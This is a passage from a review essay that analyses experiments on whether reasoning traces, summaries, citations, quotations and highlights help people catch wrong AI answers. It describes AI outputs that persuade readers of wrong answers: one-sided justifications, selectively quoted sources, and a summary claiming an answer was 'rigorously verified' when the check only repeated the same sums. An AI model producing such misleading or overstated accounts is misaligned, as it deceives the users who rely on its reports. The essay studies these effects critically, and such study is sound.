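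Recalculating would have been easy for these participants, who were undergraduates checking problems written for schoolchildren and had all taken a mathematics course beyond high school. Zhou and colleagues reply that checking a solution is a different skill from producing one, as reviewing code is different from writing it. I agree, but a reviewer who can quickly work out the right answer has an advantage that disappears on harder problems. On those problems, the displays might help less, because readers would have nothing to compare the model's answer with, or more, because the reasoning would be harder to follow in plain text. The solutions were also short enough for a seven-step graph to fit comfortably on a screen, which a graph of a hundred-step trace would not.

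The displays didn't differ significantly for any of the nine types of error. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the benefits apply to errors in general, but each person saw only one example of each type, so these comparisons were too small to detect any but a very large difference. It would be useful to know whether the graph helped with missing steps, which no display can highlight directly.

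Participants' opinions of the displays only partly matched their results. Graph readers gave the highest ratings for understanding the solution and identifying faulty steps, which fits their scores. Stepwise-text readers found far more of the faulty steps than plain-text readers did, but both groups gave their displays low ratings on both points. The stepwise text was the display people most wanted to use for studying maths. Each participant rated only the display they had used, so the ratings are not direct comparisons.

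It is also unclear why plain text did so much worse here when prose did as well as any format in Lim and colleagues' experiment. Their participants saw each problem six times, which may have helped them with every format.

### Showing the reasoning on request

Step controls hide later steps at first, but a reader who keeps pressing the forward button sees the whole solution. With an on-request view, a reader may give a verdict without ever seeing the faulty step, so the evidence for step controls doesn't apply there.

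Designers call this approach progressive disclosure, and it goes back to early word processors. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) proposes using it to explain AI decisions, so that software gives explanations when the situation calls for them, as people do. The software might show a predicted risk score with one short explanation and give more when the user asks. The main benefit is that users don't get overwhelmed. The proposal came out of two user studies, but the paper doesn't test whether people catch more mistakes.

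In a controlled comparison, *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people recruited online six factual questions each, with an AI's answers and reasoning. The reasoning appeared together with the answer for 23 people, after a short delay for 22, and only when they clicked a button for the other 23. Half of the explanations contained a flaw, and some ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. After each question, participants accepted or rejected the answer and rated their trust and confidence.

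| | Shown at once | After a delay | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 89% | 95% | 88% |
| Trust in the information (out of 5) | 3.92 | 3.91 | 4.03 |
| Confidence in the decision (out of 7) | 5.66 | 5.60 | 5.59 |

How the reasoning was displayed had no significant effect on any measure. Sun and colleagues suggest that readers care more about how reliable the reasoning is than about how an interface reveals it. Their data do show that reliability matters. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They also accepted 96% when the model expressed confidence and 84% when it expressed doubt.

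But the study was too small to show that the format makes no difference. The researchers calculated in advance that they needed 48 people to detect a medium-sized effect. That number makes sense for testing the effects of flaws and expressions of confidence, because each person saw every version of those. But each person saw only one format, and a simple comparison of three separate groups needs about 160 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, the effect of hiding the reasoning could have been anywhere from lowering the acceptance rate by about 11 percentage points to raising it by about 9.

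An even bigger problem is that accepting an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. In the example the paper prints, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. According to the flawed reasoning, Miami is in California, but it is also on the Atlantic and therefore not on the West Coast. That answer is right despite the error, so a person who accepts it has made the correct decision. If the other questions worked the same way, no participant could have shown overreliance. The lower acceptance rate for flawed reasoning would then mean that some people rejected right answers because they noticed something wrong in the explanation.

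That finding is still useful because it shows that readers pay some attention to reasoning, but it doesn't show which format helps them reject wrong answers. Sun and colleagues also asked participants whether the reasoning was correct, which is closer to a test of error detection, but they don't report the replies for each format.

They also don't report how many people clicked the button. If nobody did, the experiment compared reasoning with no reasoning. If everyone clicked immediately, the on-request group saw almost the same thing as the people who were shown the reasoning from the start. The existing data may allow an indirect check, because the flaws and the expressions of confidence were both in the hidden text and couldn't affect anyone who left it closed. If they made little difference to acceptance in the on-request group, many people probably never opened it.

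### Three systems for exploring reasoning

Other researchers have built more ambitious displays. Their studies are useful for learning what people like and how they use such systems, but none fairly compares how many errors people catch.

Hippo shows the reasoning as a tree that grows one branch at a time and pauses when it needs information from the user. Pang and colleagues tested it with 16 people, who also used an editable plain-text version. Each person considered whether to step in when ageing parents struggle with money and whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of their hospitality. Participants then rated both systems on seven-point scales. On average, they gave Hippo 6.0 and plain text 3.4 for how well the layout showed the logic, and 6.3 and 4.7 for awareness of the model's assumptions.

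Participants' confidence in their own decisions also rose, from 5.1 to 6.1, but their caution in reading the response didn't change significantly. Seven people felt more cautious with Hippo, seven less cautious and two the same. One of the less cautious participants said that working through the reasoning made them trust the final response more. We can't tell from the study whether that trust was reasonable or a sign of overreliance, because the dilemmas have no correct answers.

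ReasonDiag, the system in *When the Chain Breaks*, is designed specifically to find errors. It places every step of a trace along a horizontal line and marks suspicious steps in red. Red arcs connect each marked step to the later steps that depend on it. Two other views show a summary of each section and the original text. The system decides which steps to mark by checking facts through web searches and using a logic solver to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

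Sixteen people used ReasonDiag to examine two faulty traces, one about arithmetic and one about baseball statistics. They rated it 6.3 out of 7 for locating faulty steps and 6.0 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. But the paper doesn't report how many found the errors, and nobody examined the same traces as plain text. Participants also knew they were looking for mistakes, and both traces contained some.

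The red marks help readers independently of the layout, but they are often wrong. On 13 hand-labelled test traces, the system caught 80% of the faulty statements on average, but only 31% of the statements it marked were faulty. On the longest trace, which had 154 statements to check, only 5% of the marked statements were faulty. Many of the false alarms arose when the system misjudged one early step and then marked the steps that relied on it. The developers accept this because they think readers can dismiss a false alarm more easily than they can search a long trace for a missed error. That may be true for patient readers, but others could easily start to ignore the marks or distrust correct reasoning. A study of ReasonDiag would need to include correct traces to test this.

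Some participants also struggled with the connecting lines. One said that when many lines crossed, it became impossible to tell which steps they joined. The developers of *ReTrace* tried a graph on four experts and then dropped it, partly because crossing links made dense traces harder to follow. Graphs did well in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where the solutions had seven steps at most, but these problems suggest that the advantage may not hold for long traces.

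*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes the third system, which helps people make decisions from long documents. The system divides the reasoning into elements such as the goal, the assumptions, a table comparing the options, and the likely consequences. The user can check and edit each element before the model writes the next. The system also searches the document for passages that support or contradict each claim. If it finds evidence against an assumption, it switches that assumption off, and the user can switch it back on. In one example, a student uses a 290-page report on the future of jobs to choose a career.

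Thirteen people made one decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro, a commercial reasoning model, and wrote down their reasons. Raters who didn't know which system each person had used judged the Criticality rationales to be better. This is stronger evidence than the users' own ratings because it measures the quality of something they produced. However, people can write a good rationale without catching any errors. Criticality also writes an executive summary with a recommendation and its trade-offs, which could have given people much of what they needed for a good rationale. The two systems differ in many other ways too, so the arrangement of the reasoning may have had little to do with the result.

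### Do people open what is hidden?

On-request detail can only help if people request it, and there is little data on how often they do. Sun and colleagues didn't report click counts, and Zhou and colleagues recorded every use of their step controls but didn't publish the totals.

The best figures come from a question that Pang and colleagues asked their 16 participants, all of whom used chatbots more than once a week. Two never reviewed a model's reasoning and nine did so rarely, meaning one to three times in every ten. Only three did so most of the time or always. These are self-reports from a small group, and people don't always remember such habits accurately. Still, if they are typical, most hidden reasoning stays hidden. (Eight of the nine people surveyed before the design of ReasonDiag said they sometimes or often reviewed reasoning, but the researchers had deliberately chosen experienced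 users.)

The default setting seems to matter a great deal. Hippo shows every branch unless the user collapses it, but nobody in the study collapsed anything while the tree was growing, and only three people did so afterwards. Most people apparently leave a display as they find it. If they also do so when it starts out closed, the designer's choice of default largely determines what readers see. One exception was a financial analyst who tried Hippo on a possible company acquisition and collapsed each branch as it appeared, to keep the tree manageable.

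The four experts in the ReTrace pilot study all started with the summaries and used them to decide what to open. One said they would not click on the other boxes. This is efficient, and the designers intended it, but experts who read this way can find only the errors that appear in the summaries or in the boxes the summaries lead them to open.

In many products, even readers who ask for the full reasoning can't see it. A survey in *When the Chain Breaks* found that, as of March 2026, the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary of the model's reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the original text. A summary may leave out the faulty step, so a reader who checks it could miss the error.

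### What hiding detail can cost

The argument for hiding detail is that people don't read long traces carefully. One participant in Pang and colleagues' study admitted to skimming the plain-text reasoning in less than a minute. If readers will skip most of the text, it may be better to give them an overview and let them concentrate on one part.

Whether on-request detail helps depends on how often readers open the right section. As an invented example, suppose that people who see a whole trace spot the error 40% of the time, and people who open the right section spot it 80% of the time. If the summaries give no clue to the error, hiding the detail improves detection only if more than half of readers open that section. If the solution is short and people who see all of it spot the error 75% of the time, about 94% of readers would have to open the right section just to do equally well. On-request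 views therefore make more sense for long reasoning than for short.

Better comprehension of a model's reasoning doesn't show that readers will catch its errors. ReTrace divides a trace into phases, each with a one-sentence summary that opens to show more detailed summaries and then the original text. In a study of 18 people, two versions of this display helped readers understand the reasoning with less perceived effort than the raw text did, and summarise the model's strategy more accurately. But a reader can summarise a strategy accurately and still miss a wrong number in one of its steps, especially if it takes two clicks to see that number.

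The summaries can also be misleading. In one of ReTrace's examples, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, gets $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents, and so needs another $5. The model gets this right and then checks its work. A different model's summary of the check says the answer was "rigorously verified" through multiple methods. The full text of the check repeats the same sums, rereads the question and puts the same numbers into an equation. Only the rereading could have caught a misunderstanding of the question. If the answer had been wrong, a reader who saw only the summary would have had an extra reason to believe it.

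Only some errors are visible from the top level. In the bathroom problem, a reader could suspect the length of 12 feet without opening anything. The cyclist's average speed of 25 km/h is harder to suspect because it lies between the two speeds, as an average should. The mistake is in the method, and a reader who doesn't open that step has little reason to doubt the result.

A display can also save readers effort without hiding text. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment in which an AI suggested a route through a maze. Some people saw the route highlighted on the maze, while others got written directions, such as left, left, up, right, down. Readers can check the highlighted route at a glance but have to trace the written directions step by step, even though both contain the whole route. The colours and summaries in Zhou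 and colleagues' displays may similarly make the steps easier to check while keeping them all available.

When a trace is too long to show in full, the wording of the top level probably matters most. A line such as "Length: 12 feet" gives readers a value to check and a reason to open the working if it looks odd. The longer line "Calculated the length of the room" leaves out the value, so readers can't tell from it whether the working needs a closer look.

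## Does cited evidence help readers reject wrong answers?

Cited evidence can help readers reject wrong answers, but mostly when it appears without an AI's argument for the answer. In experiments, people who saw only source text accepted fewer AI mistakes than people who read an AI's explanation. When people saw both, more than half of that advantage disappeared.

Readers of cited evidence check whether a source supports a claim, whereas readers of a chain of thought check whether each step follows from earlier ones. To check a claim against a source, a reader may not need to know how the model reached it. For example, if a model says that The Shins formed in 1996, anyone can look up the date.

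Evidence comes in several forms. A link points to a whole document and leaves the reader to find the relevant part. A retrieved passage is a block of source text that a search system selects because it seems relevant, though it may not support the answer. A quotation is usually a sentence or two meant to settle the claim. A highlight connects a step in the reasoning to the words it relies on, in a source or in the question itself. Quotations and highlights save the reader most of the searching, but the system chooses what the reader looks at.

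### Source text or an explanation?

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements about Wikipedia topics to fool other players. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system found, and a third saw a short explanation from ChatGPT with its verdict. A fourth got both, with citations connecting the explanation to the paragraphs. (The fifth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim.)

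Overall, people who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for people with the paragraphs and 74% for people with the explanation. The explanation was also much faster to use than the paragraphs. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and the explanation made people less accurate on those claims.

| | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
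|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The first two groups never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so their rows show how hard the same claims were without it.

The 19-point gap between paragraphs and explanation in the second column is probably real (p ≈ 0.03 on a two-sided test of the published averages), although each person saw only four or five of these claims. The evidence that a wrong explanation was worse than no help is weaker (p ≈ 0.1 on the same test).

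The paragraphs raised accuracy on these claims only from 49% to 54%. ChatGPT had the same paragraphs and still got the claims wrong, so the evidence was probably hard to interpret or incomplete. People also had nearly 1,900 words to read for each claim, which they can only have skimmed in two and a half minutes. The paragraphs' main advantage was that they didn't steer readers towards the wrong verdict.

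The fourth group saw the display closest to an ordinary AI answer with citations. They took as long as the people who had only the paragraphs, so they apparently read the evidence. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did only eight points better than people who had only the explanation, which isn't a significant difference.

The model was GPT-3.5, so its error rate is out of date. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. When people with only the explanation overruled a wrong verdict, the most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself.

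*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared similar formats on the simpler task of checking facts that an AI had extracted from an article. The 162 participants checked 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers contained planted errors. One group had the full article, another had its three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had a second AI's explanation. The approximate rates below are derived from the accuracy and acceptance rate that the paper reports for each group.

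| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Discrimination, d′ | Leaning, c | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 33 |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 25 |

People with the explanation accepted about three wrong answers in five. But d′ barely differs between the groups, so the formats seem to have changed how readily people accepted answers much more than how well they could tell right from wrong. (The d′ for the explanation is imprecise because the false alarm rate is so close to zero.)

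The instructions may have caused part of this effect. The researchers told the explanation group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but they had told that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected. People could reasonably trust what they thought was an independent check.

### Links that nobody opens

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

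| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 22% | 33% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Links | 32% | 27% |
| Explanation and links | 23% | 20% |

With no help, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers tended to sound more plausible. With links, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones, and d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, rose from about −0.3 to just above zero (chance level). The explanation alone made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Adding it to the links removed most of the improvement in rejecting wrong answers.

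Even with links alone, people accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, although each had four answers with links. When people opened a link for a wrong answer, they were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. That difference may partly reflect who chose to click. People were still usually wrong after opening a link, perhaps because they didn't find the relevant line.

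People describe themselves as more careful than this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and only 39 said they never check the answers. Reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common methods of checking that respondents reported. The two results are compatible, since someone who checks one answer in twenty can honestly say that they check. People also open sources more often when they are being watched. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the rate of opening sources was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

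Links can affect readers who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust, even when the researchers chose them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though some may have checked because they were already suspicious. A random link gives no reason to believe an answer, so the extra trust is misplaced, and readers can correct it only by opening the link.

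A quotation beside the claim removes the need to click. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who tended to prefer excerpts to bare links because excerpts took less effort to check and showed exactly what came from the source. In their experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators affected first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment did not measure whether anyone checked a source.

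### Quotations without a verdict

The most detailed comparison of these formats is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People rated the factual accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. A separate AI assistant had already split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they showed and given a verdict.

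One group of raters worked without help. Nine other groups of about 70 people each saw different parts of the assistant's output. Some saw only search results, while others also saw the quotations, the reasoning, the verdicts or a confidence score. One group saw two opposing cases. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about. The assistant's verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time, so raters had good reason not to defer to it.

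| | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

(The paper doesn't print the 45%, but the other figures imply it.)

Quotations were the only format that helped raters when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the assistant was right, but made raters do much worse when it was wrong. The columns group results by whether the assistant's verdict was right, not by whether Gemini's sentence was true, so they aren't detection and false alarm rates.

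The overall benefit of the quotations is uncertain. It was the only significant improvement among nine comparisons with the unassisted group, and its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Search results without selected quotations left accuracy almost unchanged, at 69%. This suggests that selecting the right lines matters, but the difference between the quotation and search-result groups wasn't significant.

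Quotations also stopped making a significant difference once the raters had more practice. By a later round, their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%, and seeing the assistant's full output, with verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy. Quotations may mainly help people who don't yet know what to search for.

Quotations may still be useful for dividing work between people and AI. When the assistant decided the sentences it was confident about and people with quotations decided the rest, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the assistant alone. But some of the people with quotations had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the 2-point difference between having quotations and having no help.

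*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by one of the same researchers, tested an assistant that gave answers and reasons but couldn't search the web for evidence. Raters judged questions on topics such as factual accuracy, bias and deception by AI systems, and the researchers took the most common answer from three people. On questions that the model got wrong when it worked alone, this answer was right 37% of the time without help, but only 21% of the time when people saw up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. On one set of factual questions, accuracy was 26 points lower with the assistant's help. The paper treats these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

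### Highlights that reassure

The evidence for a step can also be in the question. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) propose Highlighted Chain of Thought, a method in which the model first rewrites the question with tags around the key facts. It then writes its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses those facts, and the interface turns the tags into coloured highlights. For the bathroom floor, "20 tiles" would be the same colour in the question and the working.

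The method also makes models somewhat more accurate, but the test with readers excluded that effect. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, with two minutes for each. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights and the others saw the same text without them, which isolated the effect of the display better than most experiments on formats do.

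| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 55% | 84% | 47 |
| Without highlights | 72% | 79% | 62 |

Highlights made readers about a quarter faster but much worse at catching wrong answers. The drop in detection is probably real (p ≈ 0.01, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming groups of about equal size). Readers' improvement on right answers could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.4). Highlights made readers more inclined to accept answers and slightly less able to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from 1.4 to 1.1).

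Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights could still improve readers' accuracy in everyday use. By their figures, this would happen only if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. Readers would also accept 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights, and the gain in accuracy isn't worth that if those mistakes are serious.

A highlight shows that a number came from the question, but not that the model used it correctly. In the bathroom solution that wrongly converts 120 inches to 12 feet, every highlighted fact would still come from the question. Matching colours could easily make the working look already checked. So the colours may not have been what helped readers of the displays that Zhou and colleagues tested.

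### How a genuine source can mislead

Sometimes a source is real and relevant but doesn't support the claim. In an example from Si and colleagues, the researchers told ChatGPT to argue that a claim was true, and it wrote that, according to Wikipedia, the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. He actually ranks fifth, but some readers believed ChatGPT. Opening the source would have exposed the mistake, but the reference to Wikipedia probably made the answer more convincing to readers who didn't open it.

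Selective quotation is harder to catch because the quoted words are in the source. In *Explainable Biomedical Claim Verification with Large Language Models*, Liang and Sonntag use a study which found that 35.5% to 50.3% of people with serious mental disorders in developed countries, and 76.3% to 85.4% in less-developed ones, had received no treatment in the previous year. Suppose an AI claims that at most half of such people in poorer countries go untreated, and quotes only "35.5% to 50.3% of serious cases … received no treatment". The quotation leaves out that this range is for developed countries and that the range for poorer ones is much higher. DeepMind's assistant quoted continuous text word for word, which prevents invented quotations and cuts like this one, but it could still have left out the sentence before or after.

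A model can also report a source correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion. One of Theta's answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. Checking the sources would only confirm the two numbers, so readers have to notice that the numbers contradict the answer. Kim and colleagues found that people rejected 30% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it didn't. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the difference may be partly due to differences between the questions.

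Several newer interfaces are designed to make these problems visible. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) notes that AI answer engines frequently make statements that their cited sources don't support. Its system lets readers split a sentence in a cited AI answer into separate claims and see excerpts that support or contradict each one. Contradicting excerpts could be a good defence against selective quotation if the system finds them.

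*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches claims in an AI's answer with evidence in research papers, and marks unsupported claims and omitted information. In a test with 26 researchers, the interface significantly lowered their trust compared with a plainer one. The drop is encouraging if it was mainly in their trust of wrong answers, but harmful if they came to distrust right answers just as much. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) argues that interfaces should also help readers judge how a supported claim relates to its source. For example, a claim that restates a finding about one country needs less scrutiny than one that extends the finding to the whole world.

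Liang and Sonntag tested their own system with four medical students. When the students could see the AI's analysis of the evidence, agreement between them rose from 0.74 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the researchers had no correct answers to compare with, so agreement may have risen only because the students deferred to the same AI.

Many specialists find citations hard to check even without AI. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, a 2026 survey of 203 people who review academic papers, found that 47% thought checking citations took substantial mental effort, and 37% reported that it wasn't clear why an author had chosen a particular citation.

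### Which answers can a source settle?

Evidence can replace displayed reasoning when a source states the answer outright. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people were similarly accurate with all three formats on simple facts, such as a study's location. For longer answers, such as a list of threats to an animal or a summary of the main finding, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the AI's explanation. They also did somewhat better than those with three paragraphs, but not significantly. A short extract can confirm one item on a list without showing that another is missing or invented.

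When an answer combines several facts, readers need evidence for each fact and the step that combines the facts. For the question about Brazil, they need two population figures and the division. A subquestion tree could show all three, with a quotation under each factual answer, much as Ought has put quotations at the bottom of its trees of claims.

Cited evidence helps much less with arithmetic, logic and proofs. As in the bathroom floor example, readers can use it to check what goes into a calculation, but rarely to check whether the calculation is right.

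Quotations are also poor evidence that something doesn't exist or that a list is complete. One false claim in the study by Si and colleagues was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. A reader who had both the paragraphs and ChatGPT's correct explanation found mention of only a couple of tours, but still judged the claim true. The ten paragraphs contained all the evidence needed for about 82% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest. To interpret a gap like this, a reader needs to know where the system searched and what it searched for.

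## Does seeing the reasoning make readers accept wrong answers?

People who see an AI's reasoning usually become more willing to accept its answer. Whether they also accept more wrong answers is less clear, because the additional answers they accept can be mostly right. In the experiment that tested this most directly, people who saw a full reasoning trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers at almost exactly the same rate. Explanations written to defend an answer have more often led people to accept wrong answers.

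### Hard problems with half the answers wrong

A reader who can solve a problem can compare the AI's answer with their own and ignore the reasoning, which hides any effect the reasoning might have. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore chose problems that their participants probably couldn't solve. They recruited high-school graduates online and used maths, physics and chemistry questions from a very competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes.

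Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus of 25 cents for each correct verdict. The five groups had 25 people each. One saw only the answer, another also saw the model's full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation. The researchers produced it by telling a second model that the answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and asking the model to explain why. The fifth saw the second model's arguments both for and against the answer.

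| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that were right | Discrimination, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

The paper doesn't report d′, so the last column is calculated from the first two. The accuracy figures come from the paper's appendix. Those in the paper's main tables differ by at most about one percentage point, and they show 60.4% accuracy for both the full trace and the two-sided arguments.

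The second column matters most here, and the paper's other figures provide a check on it. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. When half the answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted is:

recall × (1 − precision) / precision

Calculated from the printed precision and recall, the share of wrong answers people accepted was about 53% with the answer alone, 55% with the trace, 52% with the summary, 58% with the one-sided explanation and 47% with the two-sided arguments. The trace made almost no difference to this share, whichever set of figures is used.

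### Did the traces only persuade?

Readers accepted more answers when they saw the trace, but nearly all of the extra acceptance went to right answers, and the trace had the highest d′ of the five formats. These results don't fit Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. That is a fair worry about the one-sided explanation.

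The disagreement comes partly from how the paper measures the problem. It defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was 47.3% with the answer only, 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, 43.6% with the summary, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided arguments. Every kind of explanation lowered false trust, although the paper's introduction says that traces and one-sided explanations significantly raised it. The researchers suggest that the answer-only group did badly because its members knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they recruited all five groups in the same way, so this would mean that the explanations helped.

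However, the trace's benefit is far from certain. The paper's significance tests compare each group only with the two-sided group, so they don't compare the trace with the answer alone. A simple test on the published rates gives p ≈ 0.03 for the rise in right answers accepted, but that test treats the verdicts as independent, even though each person gave eight. A rough 95% confidence interval for the trace's advantage in d′ runs from −0.1 to 0.9. The trace could also have raised or lowered acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 14 points.

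The study does show that a visible trace is a poor safeguard. People could see all the reasoning and had money at stake, but still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Participants' opinions of the trace suggest how they used it. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't, but they were more accurate when they didn't (67%, compared with 56%). The published figures also imply that the AI's answer was wrong for 56% of the traces people found unhelpful and 45% of those they found helpful. An unconvincing trace was therefore a slight warning sign, and readers who took it as one did better, but feeling that they had followed the reasoning gave readers little reason to accept the answer as often as they did.

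Readers rated the one-sided explanation most helpful (83%) and the full trace least helpful (57%). This ranking should be reversed, because the trace comes from the model that gave the answer, while a different model wrote the one-sided explanation afterwards.

### Did it matter how well people knew the problem?

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution at once, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in each case.

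| | Knew it at once | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| Full trace | 63.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Arguments on both sides | 61.5 | 64.0 | 56.7 |

People who knew the solution did best when they saw only the answer, which makes sense because they could compare it with their own. But this column is very unreliable. Some of its percentages match 7 out of 11, 10 out of 13 and 8 out of 13, which suggests the counts are so small that a few different verdicts could reverse the order.

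The other two columns are more useful. People who couldn't solve a problem did slightly worse than chance with the answer alone, and better with any kind of explanation. Palod and colleagues say that two-sided arguments help most when readers are unsure of themselves. This holds in the middle column, by two points, but among people who couldn't solve the problem at all, the trace did slightly better than the two-sided arguments on both accuracy and false trust. Neither gap is large enough to justify choosing one format over the other.

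### Are arguments on both sides better?

The two-sided arguments had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, and Palod and colleagues recommend them as a first step towards better explanations. Compared with the answer alone, they look good on both counts, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. (The summary did the same, by smaller margins, although the paper says that only the two-sided arguments did.)

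Compared with readers of the full trace, readers of the two-sided arguments were seven percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer, but also seven points less likely to accept a right one. They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. At these rates, trace readers would judge more answers correctly if the AI were usually right (72% against 66% when one answer in ten is wrong), and fewer if it were usually wrong (49% against 55% when nine in ten are wrong).

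The statistical support is also fragile. In the paper's main analysis, which allows for differences between people and between problems, verdicts were significantly more accurate with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (p = 0.032). But in a simple comparison of accuracy rates, the gain was 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17, which includes zero. The main analysis also found that people were significantly more likely to accept a wrong answer with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one (p = 0.017). It found no significant difference between the two-sided arguments and the trace on any measure of accuracy or acceptance.

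In one printed example of this format, the problem is an integral and the AI's answer, option A, is right. Most of the case against that answer lists mistakes someone might make, such as mishandling a substitution, without claiming that the model made any of them. It also includes a more useful point, that the answer would be option B if a certain smaller integral came out as −1 instead of 1. A reader who knows some calculus could check that value, but other readers would only be given a reason to doubt a right answer.

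Showing readers arguments for both sides can also sway them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of 200 answers to commonsense questions. The ratings shifted when people read a model's argument for an answer, its argument against, or both, even though people could have relied on their own knowledge. If a model argues one side more skilfully than the other, readers may favour that side whether or not it is right.

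### Full traces and lower scores

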